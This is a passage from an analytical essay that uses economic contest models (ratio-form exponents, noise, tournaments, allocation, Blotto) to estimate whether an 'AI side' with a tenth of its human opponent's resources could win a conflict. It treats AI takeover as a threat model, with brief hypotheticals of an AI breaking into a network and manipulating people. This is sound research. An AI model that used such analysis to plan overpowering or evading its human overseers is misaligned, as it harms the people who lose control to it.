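The straight line therefore appears in several games, but its slope varies too much between them for m = 1 to be a general law. A player with a tenth of its opponent's training compute would win about 5% of games with the Hex exponent and 22% with the Connect Four exponent.

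The straight line does not hold in every game. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that in checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds, larger networks played better only up to a certain size and then got worse. Perfect play was not the cause, because Oware players trained with different settings reached higher ratings. The largest networks had become better at endgames, which are easy to solve by searching ahead, and worse at openings, which matter more. They add that nobody yet has a full theory of why Elo ratings rise with resources as they do. Zheng and colleagues likewise argue that one should not expect such laws in every environment. In Craftax, the best model size did not always grow with compute, even though the overall trend looked smooth.

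### Chess engines

Under the search model, Elo ratings rise in a straight line over time if compute grows exponentially. In the toy model, each doubling of compute adds about 120 Elo points. If compute doubles every 18 months, as in one version of Moore's law, it doubles about 6.7 times in a decade, which adds about 800 points. The AI researcher Jacob Hilton compared this prediction with the history of chess programs and thought it was slightly too high overall but similar to their fastest progress.

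The comparison is rough because chess programs also improved through better software. If software made each calculation more useful, effective compute grew faster than Moore's law, and the toy model would predict more than 800 points, overestimating progress even further. A lower exponent would reduce the prediction. With Connect Four's exponent of 0.55, for example, faster hardware alone would add about 440 points per decade.

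### Where the derivation fails

The formula treats ideas as independent. If all ten of the opponent's ideas are variations on one approach and succeed or fail together, they are worth little more than one idea. If they are identical, the AI side's chance with one idea rises from 9.1% to 50%. An AI side that runs a thousand copies of one model could have the same problem, since the copies may keep proposing the same thing. Letina and Schmutzler's *Inducing Variety* studies contests in which nobody knows the best line of research in advance, and finds that a variety of approaches is valuable for that reason. Intelligence might therefore help a side by making its ideas more varied, even if it had no more of them and they were no better on average.

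The formula also assumes that a better idea is always possible. Suppose instead that quality has a ceiling: one idea in ten is perfect, and a tie between perfect ideas goes to either side with equal chance. A side with 30 ideas against 300 then has a 96% chance of finding a perfect idea, so it wins about 48% of the time instead of the 9.1% the formula gives. With 1 idea against 10, the ratio is the same but the ceiling helps much less, because it favours the side with fewer resources only when that side has enough of them to get close to it.

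Whether an activity has a ceiling can depend on what people want from it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two software engineers who use AI. One wants the AI to complete tasks of a fixed length correctly, so its success rate cannot exceed 100%. The other wants it to complete ever longer tasks, and task length has no obvious limit. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with an upper limit, developers with a fixed budget eventually catch up with developers whose budgets grow exponentially, because both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. On many measures without a limit, the gap never closes. They class strength at games as unlimited, which is reasonable for a game like chess today but wrong for Hex on a small board.

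Another assumption is that each side chooses its number of ideas in advance. Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, let each side examine an idea before deciding whether to pay for another. With two equal sides, a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per idea, each side keeps searching until it finds an idea in the top 2%. Each spends 50 on average, twice as much as in the ratio form with m = 1. A side's chance of winning is then unrelated to the number of ideas it examined. For example, a side that needed 100 ideas to reach the top 2% is no more likely to win than one that needed five.

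Finally, a side has to know which of its ideas is best. An AI can test a strategy for Hex by playing millions of games against itself, but a new drug or a military plan may be impossible to judge without a trial in the world, which takes time and money. A side that picks one of its ideas at random gains nothing from having the others. Suppose the AI side can run only one trial while its opponent can run ten. If it can't tell good ideas from bad ones beforehand, it wins only one time in eleven, however fast it thinks. If it could reliably pick the best of ten ideas before running its trial, that trial would be as good as its opponent's ten, and the contest would be even.

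## Intelligence as a more decisive contest

Intelligence might reduce the role of luck in a contest, whereas a multiplier makes one side stronger and leaves the role of luck unchanged. Better forecasts, more reliable equipment and clearer communications all leave less to chance, so the stronger side wins more often. In the ratio form, this means a higher exponent m, which always applies to both sides.

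### Who gains from a higher exponent

A higher m helps whichever side has more effective effort, even if the other side is more intelligent. In the ten-to-one example, raising m from 1 to 2 cuts the AI side's chance of winning from 9.1% to 1.0%. If the AI side's effort is multiplied by 20, the same change raises its chance from 67% to 80%. Without that multiplier, the AI side would do better if luck mattered more, since a pure lottery would give it a 50% chance.

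If intelligence only removed luck, the side with fewer resources would do worse if it were clever than if it were stupid. Anyone who thinks that intelligence helps an underdog has to either add something to this account, such as an effort multiplier, or suppose that intelligence removes only a side's own errors.

### Whose intelligence sets the exponent

Jia and colleagues describe m as "common to all contestants". Hirshleifer called it the "mass effect parameter" and treated Lanchester's equations as the limit when m goes to infinity. In both descriptions, m is a property of the contest, like its terrain or rules.

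Wang (2010), in *Punishment and Accuracy Level in Contests*, connects the exponent with the judge's intelligence rather than the contestants'. Someone marking an essay competition can raise m by spending longer on each essay and comparing more of them. FIFA, the world football federation, made a similar choice in 1976 when it replaced replays of drawn matches with penalty shoot-outs, which Wang considers closer to a random draw. On this reading, an AI would raise m by marking the essays, which would give no special help to an AI that had entered the competition.

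No judge picks the winner of a war, so m depends on things like weapons, terrain and information. A technology that gave both armies a clear view of the battlefield might raise m.

### When the sides choose their efforts

Contestants also adjust their effort to the exponent m. Wang studied two contestants with no spending limit, the weaker of whom pays c times as much for each unit of effort. At low exponents, the weaker contestant wins with probability 1/(1 + c^m), which falls as m rises. Total effort rises with m at first, because effort counts for more, then falls as the weaker contestant cuts back and the stronger one follows. With a tenfold difference in cost, total effort peaks at an m of about 0.67.

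Sahm (2022) found the same rise and fall in effort when the contestants value the prize differently, in *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*. The more unequal they are, the lower the exponent that gets the most effort out of them. An organiser who wants both sides to try hard therefore has a reason to leave some luck in the outcome.

At high exponents the weaker side does better than the fixed-effort formula suggests. Wang shows that with costs of ten to one and m at 2 or more, there is an equilibrium in which the weaker side takes part only one time in ten and wins half of those contests, so its overall chance is 5% however high m goes. With fixed efforts of 1 and 10, its chance was 1.0% at m = 2 and would fall towards zero as m rose. Because the weaker side so often stays out, the stronger side has no reason to make enough effort to overwhelm it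 every time, and each side has to guess how much effort the other will make. Some uncertainty about the result therefore remains even when m is so high that the side making more effort always wins.

The 5% does not apply directly to the ten-to-one example, because there the AI side has a fixed budget, not just a higher cost. A side that can never spend more than 1 unit cannot surprise an opponent that always spends 10.

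### A separate exponent for each side

Since a shared exponent cannot favour the cleverer side as such, a modeller might give each side its own:

p1 = e1^m1 / (e1^m1 + e2^m2)

Suppose the first side has an exponent of 2, the second has an exponent of 1, and each spends $10 million. Measured in millions, each side's effort is 10, and the first side's chance of winning is 100/(100 + 10), or 91%. Measured in billions, each side's effort is 0.01, and the first side's chance is 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.01), or 1%, even though only the unit has changed.

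This is the practical drawback of breaking the scaling property that Riis and Clark took as an axiom. Balart, Chowdhury and Troumpounis (2017) note in *Linking Individual and Collective Contests through Noise Level and Sharing Rules* that economists regard the property as essential when effort is money or time, since the choice between euros and dollars, or hours and minutes, should not matter.

The formula's result would not depend on the units if the modeller divided both efforts by a natural unit, T, before applying the exponents. T would be an amount of effort with some real significance, such as the smallest force that can hold a front line or the cost of one working prototype. If T is $1 million and each side spends $10 million, the first side gets 91% in any currency.

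The formula then makes a definite claim, which is that equal spending favours the side with the higher exponent above T and its opponent below T. If the AI side has an exponent of 2 and a tenth of its opponent's resources, the result depends on the size of the contest:

| AI side's effort | Opponent's effort | AI side's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 T | T | 1.0% |
| T | 10 T | 9.1% |
| 10 T | 100 T | 50% |
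| 100 T | 1,000 T | 91% |

The higher exponent describes economies of scale. Doubling the AI side's budget quadruples its strength, while the same change for its opponent only doubles the opponent's strength. Some theorists use separate exponents to describe how each contestant's costs rise with effort. Intelligence could explain why one side uses large budgets so well, but the modeller would have to say what T is and why the advantage reverses below it.

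### One round or many

A contest also becomes more decisive when the sides meet repeatedly. Suppose that the winner is whoever takes the most rounds, that luck in each round is independent of luck in the others, and that m = 1 within a round. In the ten-to-one example, a multiplier of 15 gives the AI side a 60% chance in each round. Its chance of winning the whole match grows with the number of rounds, while without the multiplier it shrinks:

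| Rounds | AI side with a multiplier of 15 | AI side with no multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 65% | 2.3% |
| 11 | 75% | 0.02% |
| 101 | 98% | practically zero |

Neither side has to concentrate its resources, however many rounds there are. If both spread their budgets evenly, the ratio of their efforts in each round equals the ratio of their total budgets, and the ratio form depends only on that ratio.

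Over 101 rounds, odds of 1.5 to one in each round become odds of about 46 to one for the match. Raising the exponent in a single round from 1 to about 9.5 would have the same effect. For closely matched sides, the exponent of the whole match grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds roughly doubles it. An observer who saw only the final results could mistake a long contest for one in which someone had used a clever method to remove luck.

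Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, study unequal players who fight n battles, for example for a prize that goes to whoever wins the majority. They prove that each player puts the same predictable effort into every battle if the exponent in each is at most 2/(n + 1). That limit is 1 for a single battle, 0.5 for three and about 0.02 for 101. The limit falls as n grows because many slightly decisive battles can make the contest overall very decisive.

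A firm that makes thousands of small trades, or a shop that competes for customers one at a time, is close to the many-round case, while a coup or a final appeal in court is close to a single round. A war may involve hundreds of engagements or be decided on the first morning.

Engagements count as separate rounds only if they are independent. If a thousand trades all rest on one forecast, they succeed or fail together and amount to one round. Early results may also affect later ones, as when an army loses troops it needs for the next battle. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) models such a sequence, in which the overall winner depends on the history of the battles.

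The rule for winning overall matters too. If one success is enough, more rounds help the underdog. Suppose the AI side is trying to break into a computer network and has a 9.1% chance at each independent attempt. Although the defender is the favourite in every round, the AI side has a 61% chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts and is almost certain to do so in a hundred.

### Noise that nobody can remove

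Some luck may be beyond anyone's control. Suppose that a share q of contests comes down to a coin toss, whatever the two sides do, and the ratio form applies to the rest:

p1 = q/2 + (1 − q) × e1^m / (e1^m + e2^m)

Even a side with an unlimited advantage loses half of the coin tosses, so it cannot win more than 1 − q/2 of the time. If q is 20%, the stronger side wins at most 90% of the time and the weaker side at least 10%. In the ten-to-one example with m = 1 and no multiplier, this irreducible noise raises the AI side's chance from 9.1% to 17%.

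Balart and colleagues use this formula with m = 1. *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (2023) makes the same change to the Bradley-Terry model. It classifies chess as a game of skill, and poker and backgammon as mixtures of skill and luck. Its model separates the share of luck from the "depth of competition", which stretches or compresses the differences between players much as an exponent does.

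The distinction is hard to see when the sides are evenly matched. Balart and colleagues show that a contest with m = 1 and a 50% share of coin tosses is exactly as sensitive to a little extra effort, starting from equality, as a contest with m = 0.5 and no coin tosses. The two come apart as the sides become unequal:

| Ratio of efforts | Weaker side's chance, m = 0.5 | Weaker side's chance, half coin tosses |
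|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 to 10 | 24% | 30% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 3% | 25% |

Close contests therefore provide little evidence about whether an overwhelming favourite could still lose one time in four, which is the question that matters for a far superior AI.

Repetition also weakens the ceiling. A side that can win at most 90% of single rounds can win 97% of best-of-three matches if luck in each round is independent. The 90% limit holds for the whole struggle only if a single piece of luck, such as a storm that wrecks one side's fleet, can decide it.

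### Amegashie's noise term

Amegashie (2006), in *A contest success function with a tractable noise parameter*, offers economists another way to study luck separately from effort. The formula adds the same constant, written b here, to both sides' efforts:

p1 = (e1 + b) / (e1 + e2 + 2b)

When b is zero, this is the ratio form with m = 1. Increasing b in effect gives both sides the same larger head start, so each side's chance of winning approaches 50%. In the ten-to-one example, the AI side's chance is 15% with b = 1 and 35% with b = 10.

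The formula has the technical advantage that there is always a pair of spending amounts that neither side would want to change, however much noise there is. Tullock's formula lacks this property at high exponents.

But as Balart and colleagues point out, multiplying both budgets by the same factor changes the odds in Amegashie's formula. With b = 1, the AI side's chance of winning falls from 15% to 9.8% if both budgets are ten times larger. Like any head start, this kind of noise matters less as the contest gets bigger, and a side with enough effective effort can bring its chance as close to 100% as it likes. The term suits a disturbance of fixed size, like a judge's initial indifference between two small campaigns, but not luck that remains however much effort or skill a side applies.

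### The argument from chaos

Nobody has measured q for the kind of conflict people worry about with AI, but there is an argument that it must be above zero. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that even an unlimited intelligence could not do some tasks well. Their main evidence is chaos, the tendency of some physical systems to magnify tiny uncertainties exponentially. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess based on historical records for the same place.

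Large gains in measurement precision extend a forecast only modestly. If errors doubled every day, a measurement a thousand times as precise would extend a forecast by about ten days, and one a million times as precise by about twenty. Quantum uncertainty also rules out perfect precision. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder for an AI to manipulate. They allow that a superintelligence might predict the statistics of a chaotic system better than people can, and they say that how far chaos affects the brain as a whole is partly unsolved.

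Their critics mostly accept the physics but deny that it limits what a capable actor can achieve. Much of the dispute is about pinball. *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a related post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the ball's path becomes unpredictable after about 12 bounces and that this limits any player's skill. The post concedes that professionals avoid the problem by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so it seldom enters the part of the table where its motion is chaotic. According to one commenter, the best players can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to continue.

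Another reply is to correct course as events unfold. A commenter on the same post gives the example of fusion reactors, whose plasma is extremely chaotic and would disperse in milliseconds without control. The control systems are not very clever, but they react before the plasma can drift far. The commenter concludes that faster reactions, better predictions and stronger interventions can substitute for one another. In the contest model, frequent correction turns one round into many, and a side that is slightly better at each correction can win nearly every contest.

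These replies persuasively rebut the claim that an unpredictable world makes intelligence useless. A general who cannot forecast the weather can still equip an army for rain, and then the forecast no longer affects who wins. A limit on prediction that applies to both sides also doesn't necessarily stop the better side from winning. One of the pinball commenters argues that an AI would only have to beat humans, who face the same physical limits.

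They are weaker as evidence about war or politics, because controlling a pinball table or a plasma involves no opponent. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter points out that rivals could cancel the AI's small interventions without being especially intelligent, if they can react faster than it does. They could also base some decisions on random numbers, which no opponent can predict. An AI that loses contact with a chaotic system cannot keep steering it, so a person under the AI's influence might recover after a few weeks away from screens.

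Correction also requires sensors, agents or machines on the spot, and in the ten-to-one example the AI side has a tenth as many of them as its opponent. Another participant in the pinball discussion makes a similar point with Go, a board game in which a weaker player can start with extra stones. With enough extra stones, an average player would beat a perfect one, even though the game involves no luck.

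## Intelligence as fewer errors on one side

An intelligent side might make fewer mistakes while its opponent makes as many as before. The ratio form can't represent this because it gives both sides the same distribution of luck, and a higher exponent reduces luck for both. This case needs another standard model, in which each side has its own average performance and its own amount of noise.

### The Lazear–Rosen tournament

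The economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen introduced this model in 1981 to study competition between workers. Each contestant's performance is effort plus a random draw, and whoever performs best wins.

Suppose the first side's performance follows a normal distribution with average μ1 and standard deviation (or spread) σ1, and the second side's has average μ2 and spread σ2. If the two sides' luck is independent, the gap between their performances also follows a normal distribution. Its average is μ1 − μ2. Because variances add, its spread is √(σ1² + σ2²). The first side wins when the gap is above zero, so:

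p1 = Φ((μ1 − μ2) / √(σ1² + σ2²))

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(−1) is 16%.

Reducing either side's noise makes the denominator smaller and moves the fraction further from zero. A steadier performance by either side therefore helps the side that is ahead and hurts the side that is behind. Because the formula contains only the sum of the two variances, reducing an underdog's own variance hurts its chances as much as an equal reduction in its opponent's variance would.

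### The ten-to-one example with a steadier AI side

When luck multiplies effort, the averages in this formula are the logarithms of effort, so the AI side is behind by ln 10, or 2.30. A spread of 1.28 on each side corresponds to m = 1 in the ratio form. If the opponent's spread stays at 1.28, the AI side's chances are:

| AI side's spread | AI side has 1 unit against 10 | AI side has 10 units against 1 |
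|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% | 76% |
| 1.28 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.64 | 5.4% | 95% |
| 0 | 3.6% | 96% |

(The 10% differs slightly from the earlier 9.1% because the noise is normal instead of Gumbel.)

Removing all its own noise lowers the AI side's chance of winning from about 10% to 4%. If the AI side instead has ten times its opponent's resources, removing the noise raises its chance from 90% to 96%. The remaining 4% comes from the opponent's luck, which the AI side cannot reduce by making fewer errors. More effective effort could still reduce that 4%, but not the irreducible noise discussed earlier.

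Eliminating one side's noise has the same effect here as raising the exponent from 1 to about 1.4 for both sides. Reducing one side's errors can therefore make a contest only slightly more decisive if its opponent remains as erratic as before.

The effect on the underdog also depends on whether removing the noise preserves its median or its average performance. The table holds the AI side's median at 1. But when luck multiplies effort, good luck adds more than bad luck subtracts, so the noisy AI side's average performance is about 2.3. If it performed at a steady 2.3 instead, its chance of winning would rise from 10% to 12%. At a steady 1.5, it would win only about 7% of the time. Becoming steady therefore hurts an underdog unless its steady performance is well above its previous median.

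### More than two contestants

A steady performance is a greater handicap when there are many rivals. Suppose ten equally able contestants compete for one prize, and one of them has no noise in its performance. That contestant beats each rival half the time but beats all nine only 0.2% of the time. If it were as erratic as the others, it would win 10% of the time. If the aim were to avoid coming last, steadiness would help by the same amount, because it would cut the chance of coming last from 10% to 0.2%.

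The prizes also affect who tries hardest. Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player strength and effort in contests*, study tournaments with at least three players, in which a stronger player tends to draw a higher random term. Stronger players make more effort than weaker ones when only the winner gets a prize, but less when everyone except the worst performer gets the same prize.

### Skill as a distribution

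*A General Framework for Studying Contests* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2019) treats skill as a random draw. Each player's skill can have its own distribution, and nobody knows in advance how skilled any player will be. The model includes both the Lazear–Rosen tournament and the ratio form, with skill in place of luck.

They prove that when two players have the same costs, there is an equilibrium in which both make the same effort, even if one is usually much more skilled. A little extra effort changes the result only when the two performances would otherwise be tied. If efforts are equal, a tie means both players have turned out equally skilled, so both gain the same from trying harder.

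Bastani and colleagues also show that making one player's skill more uncertain can raise effort, contrary to the usual result that luck discourages it. In the ten-to-one example, a 1% increase in the AI side's effort raises its chance of winning by about 0.10 percentage points if its skill has a spread of 1.28, but by only 0.06 points if it has no noise. The same figures apply to its opponent. Noise makes the outcome of a lopsided contest less certain, which gives both sides more reason to try.

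### Errors that lower the average

The main objection to treating errors as pure noise is that real errors, such as an army forgetting its ammunition, rarely improve performance. They usually lower a side's average performance as well as making it more variable.

The logit choice rule, a common model of imperfect decisions, includes both effects. The chance of choosing an action is proportional to exp(λ × v), where v is the action's value and λ is the chooser's precision. With two actions worth 1 and 0, the chance of choosing the better one is:

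exp(λ) / (exp(λ) + 1)

This is Hirshleifer's difference form, with actions in place of sides and misjudgements of their value in place of luck.

| Precision λ | Average value | Spread | Average relative to random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 1.91 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If a side's effort is worth more when it chooses better actions, making fewer errors acts as a multiplier on that effort. The multiplier is limited because no choice can be better than the best available action. Its size depends on how many errors the opponent makes. In the ten-to-one example with m = 1, an AI side that never errs wins 17% of the time against an opponent that chooses at random, 12% against one with a precision of 1, and 9.5% against one with a precision of 3.

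Avoiding errors alone can give the AI side a multiplier of 10 only if its opponent wastes nine tenths of its effort. This can happen when good actions are hard to find. If only one of ten actions is worth anything, and it is worth 1, a random chooser averages 0.1 and a perfect chooser gets 1. Against a reasonably competent opponent, the AI side would need better options as well as fewer mistakes to reach 10.

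An underdog benefits from the higher average but is hurt by the narrower spread. In the earlier table, an AI side that eliminated its own noise would have to roughly double its median performance to get back to a 10% chance of winning.

The average matters more when a contest involves many decisions. Suppose two sides are equal except that one has a precision of 3 and the other a precision of 1. If the result depends on a single decision, the more precise side wins 61% of the time, with ties broken at random. If it depends on the total from a hundred independent decisions, that side wins practically every time.

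### Hitting a target

Petranka (2009), in *Essays on the Theory of Conflict*, derives a multiplier from physical precision. Each side fires at a target whose location it knows, and each shot destroys a small stretch of a line, δ wide. Shots land at random within an interval around the target, and effort can narrow that interval. If the interval is 1/g wide, a shot has a g × δ chance of hitting, so halving the width doubles the chance.

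The sides fire in rounds. The first to score m hits within a round can win the contest, and if neither does, the count returns to zero and a new round begins. As δ shrinks towards zero and hits become rare, the odds approach (g1/g2)^m. (Petranka's full formula also includes a weight for each side.) A side whose shots scatter over a tenth of the width therefore has a multiplier of 10, which would make the ten-to-one contest even.

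Precision helps an underdog here but hurts it in the Lazear–Rosen tournament, where luck can lift a performance above its average. With a target, the side is already aiming at the best possible point, so random error can only make it miss.

Petranka applies the model to an insurrection in which the government and the rebels each have one indispensable leader. The side that first kills the other's leader wins, so a small group of rebels could match a large army if it were much better at getting within range.

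The multiplier stops growing once every shot hits, and the formula is accurate only while hits are rare. Petranka concedes that this assumption is doubtful for modern weapons. Rare hits also make the contest very long, so the total resources used grow without limit unless each round uses very little. A side with few resources might run out before its precision gave it an advantage.

### Errors in chess

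Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, measured errors directly by comparing players' moves with those of a strong chess program, Rybka 3. They analysed more than 6,000 games between players with nearly equal Elo ratings, from 1600 (club level) to 2700 (world class).

Their model resembles logit choice. Let δ now be the amount by which a move is worse than the best one, after a correction that shrinks differences in lopsided positions. Each move gets a score y:

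y = exp(−(δ/s)^c)

If the best move has probability p0, a move with score y has probability p0^(1/y), so worse moves are less likely. The sensitivity parameter s measures how well a player can tell slightly inferior moves from the best one, and a lower value means a better player. The consistency parameter c measures how reliably a player avoids poor moves, and a higher value means a better player.

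| Elo rating | Sensitivity s | Consistency c | Moves matching the program's first choice | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 0.165 | 0.431 | 43% | 0.137 |
| 2000 | 0.139 | 0.454 | 46% | 0.115 |
| 2400 | 0.098 | 0.483 | 52% | 0.074 |
| 2700 | 0.078 | 0.503 | 56% | 0.056 |

Suppose a level position has only two moves, and one is a pawn worse than the other. With these parameters, a player rated 1600 chooses the worse move about 21% of the time and a player rated 2700 about 11% of the time.

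The best players' average error is about 2.4 times smaller, while the 1,100-point rating gap implies odds of about 560 to one in their favor. If a side's multiplier were the inverse of its average error, the exponent would have to be about 7 to produce those odds. Each player has dozens of chances to go wrong in a game, and a single bad move can decide it, so small differences in error add up to a large difference in results.

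The data support the objection that errors lower the average, since the measure counts every departure from the best move as a loss. They don't show whether stronger players are also steadier from game to game, because Regan and Haworth fitted averages and left variances for later work. The measurements are also less reliable for the best players. One of Rybka's designers estimated that the program would play at about 2650 to 2700 at the search depth Regan and Haworth used, so some apparent errors by players rated 2700 may have been the program's own.

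### Errors in forecasting

Forecasting is closer to the judgements that generals and executives make. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, split forecasting ability into three parts. In their example, a forecaster estimates the probability that two coin tosses will both come up heads. Learning the result of the first toss gives the forecaster information. Believing that a fair coin favours heads causes bias. Relying on an unrelated third toss adds noise, which makes the forecasts vary in ways unrelated to the outcome.

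They applied the model to a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The organisers had put the forecasters with the best records, known as superforecasters, into elite teams. On 140 questions, 30 days before the answers were known, the estimates were:

| Measure | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (0 is best) | 0.36 | −0.09 |
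| Information (1 is perfect foresight) | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise (0 is best) | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Satopää and colleagues attribute about half of the superforecasters' advantage to lower noise, a third to lower bias and the rest to better information.

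Lower noise, meaning smaller random deviations from the right probability, improves a forecaster's average score. If an event has an 80% chance, someone who always forecasts 80% gets an average Brier score of 0.16. Someone who forecasts 60% half the time and 100% the other half gets a worse score of 0.20, even though the average forecast is the same.

Noise can also fall without any gain in knowledge. Training in probabilistic reasoning reduced individuals' noise from 0.91 to 0.70 but left their information at 0.34. The Brier score improved modestly, from 0.21 to 0.19. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that their noise term might include systematic effects missing from the model, although they tested it on simulated data to make this less likely.

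A less intelligent side with more resources can get some of the same improvement. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues find in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of several people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. If ten untrained forecasters had independent noise, averaging their underlying judgements would reduce the noise from 1.02 to about 0.10, below a single superforecaster's 0.28. In the ten-to-one example, the opponent has the resources for ten times as many forecasters as the AI side.

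Averaging does not remove errors that all the forecasters share. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI systems with professional human forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of the ten best AI systems scored 0.26 points per question below a team of ten professionals. Adding the weaker systems, to make a team of all 274, widened the gap to 12.08 points per question.

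The 0.26-point gap is tiny compared with the variation between questions, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had been 20 points behind. The four best individual forecasters in summer 2026 were still professionals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar overall result on a second test.

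On these questions, the best AI systems make about as much error overall as very good human forecasters. The scores do not show how much of the AI systems' rapid improvement came from less noise, less bias or better information. There is also no evidence yet in the scores that better forecasts would give an AI side a large multiplier against an opponent that employs professional forecasters.

### Choosing how much risk to take

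A side can partly choose how noisy its performance is, and an intelligent underdog might want more noise. In the ten-to-one example with normal noise, the AI side raises its chance of winning from 10% to 24% by increasing the spread of its noise from 1.28 to 3. But at a spread of 3, luck typically multiplies or divides its performance by about 20, and few plans are as likely to produce a gain that large as an equally large loss.

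A more realistic gamble keeps average effective effort the same. Suppose the AI side can have 1 unit for certain or take a one-in-ten chance of 10 units, with nothing otherwise. If the gamble succeeds, the contest is even, so its overall chance is 5% whatever the exponent:

| Exponent m | 1 unit for certain | One-in-ten chance of 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 5% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 5% |

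The gamble is worthwhile only if m is above about 1.3. At m = 1 or below, effort has diminishing returns, so a side loses more from a bad result than it gains from an equally large good one. In a contest that depends heavily on luck, an underdog already has a fair chance and should not also gamble its effort.

The favourite may also want to be unpredictable. Suppose the higher performance always wins, and each side can vary its performance in any way that never goes below 0, but the AI side must average 1 and its opponent, the favourite, must average 10. If the favourite always performs at exactly 10, the AI side knows what it has to beat, and can win almost 10% of the time by performing just above 10 nearly one time in ten and at 0 otherwise. If the favourite instead varies its performance evenly between 0 and 20, no plan gives the AI side more than a 5% chance.

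If the AI side's multiplier is large enough to make it the favourite, the human side has a reason to gamble. Suppose the AI side has ten times as much effective effort and no noise of its own. If the human side increases the spread of its performance from 1.28 to 3 without changing the median, the AI side's chance of winning falls from 96% to 78%. The AI side cannot prevent this just by making fewer errors.

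Chess provides some evidence, though it is ambiguous. In more than 150,000 games, Regan and Haworth found that players made larger errors when they were behind than when they were ahead by the same amount. Losing players might deliberately try risky moves that a computer can refute but a human opponent may miss. However, average errors also changed steadily with the size of the advantage, even in nearly level positions, and Regan and Haworth suggest that people judge differences in value relative to how far ahead or behind they are. A player may also be behind because the position is difficult or they are having a bad day.

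*Endogenous technology choice in contests* (Klunover, 2026) models a contest with m = 1 in which identical players choose between an old technology with a certain return on effort and a new one with an uncertain return but the same average. In equilibrium, only some of them adopt the new technology. One side may therefore be steadier than the other because it chose the less risky technology, not because it is more intelligent.

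In *Distributional Competition*, Whitmeyer (2026) lets each contestant choose the whole distribution of its performance, at a cost that depends on the distribution. In a research race, for example, a firm's mix of projects determines how likely it is to make a discovery by each date. Contestants shift probability between levels of performance until no further shift would add more to their expected prize than to their costs. For a broad class of costs, more unequal prizes lead to performance that is better on average but riskier. Winner-take-all prizes are the most unequal possible, so they should encourage risk-taking even between equals. Whitmeyer assumes identical contestants, which leaves open whether a weaker side would take more risk than a stronger one.

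## Intelligence as better allocation of resources

A side with a fixed budget has to decide what to buy and where to send it. Much of what people call strategy consists of such decisions, and an intelligent side may make them better than its opponent. Unlike a multiplier on effort, this advantage has a limit, because once a side has found the best way to divide its resources, more intelligence cannot improve on it.

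### One contest, several inputs

Suppose a side's effective effort depends on two inputs, x and y, such as troops and equipment:

effective effort = √(x × y)

Each input is worth more when the side has more of the other, and a side with none of one input has no effective effort. If both inputs cost 1 per unit and the budget is 1, the best split is half and half, which gives an effective effort of 0.5. A side that spends 90% on one input and 10% on the other gets only √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3. A side that allocates perfectly therefore has 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, times the effective effort of an equally rich opponent that splits its budget 90/10. More intelligence can't raise this ratio, because no split gives more than 0.5.

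The gain depends on how badly the opponent allocates. In the ten-to-one example with m = 1, an AI side that splits its budget perfectly has these chances:

| Opponent's split | Multiplier from perfect allocation | AI side's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 60/40 | 1.02 | 9.3% |
| 75/25 | 1.15 | 10% |
| 90/10 | 1.67 | 14% |
| 99/1 | 5.0 | 33% |

Effective effort hardly changes near the best split, so moderate mistakes in allocation matter little. The contest would be even only if the opponent put 99.75% of its budget into one input. In general, if the opponent gets a fraction w of its maximum effective effort, perfect allocation is equivalent to an effort multiplier of 1/w.

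The loss from a misallocation also depends on how far one input can replace the other. If effective effort is x + y, every split is equally good, so allocation skill makes no difference. If each unit of one input needs a unit of the other, as aircraft need pilots, effective effort is the smaller of x and y. A 90/10 split then yields 0.1 instead of the 0.5 from an even split, so perfect allocation multiplies effective effort by 5. However, a commander would probably notice such a large imbalance without superhuman help.

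### Colonel Blotto and foresight

Dividing resources between places is difficult because the best division depends on what the opponent does. Game theorists study this with the Colonel Blotto game, in which two sides each divide a fixed budget among several fronts without seeing the other's division. Whichever side sends more to a front wins it, and luck plays no part. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the game to the mathematician Émile Borel in 1921 and the name to a 1950 research memorandum for the US Air Force.

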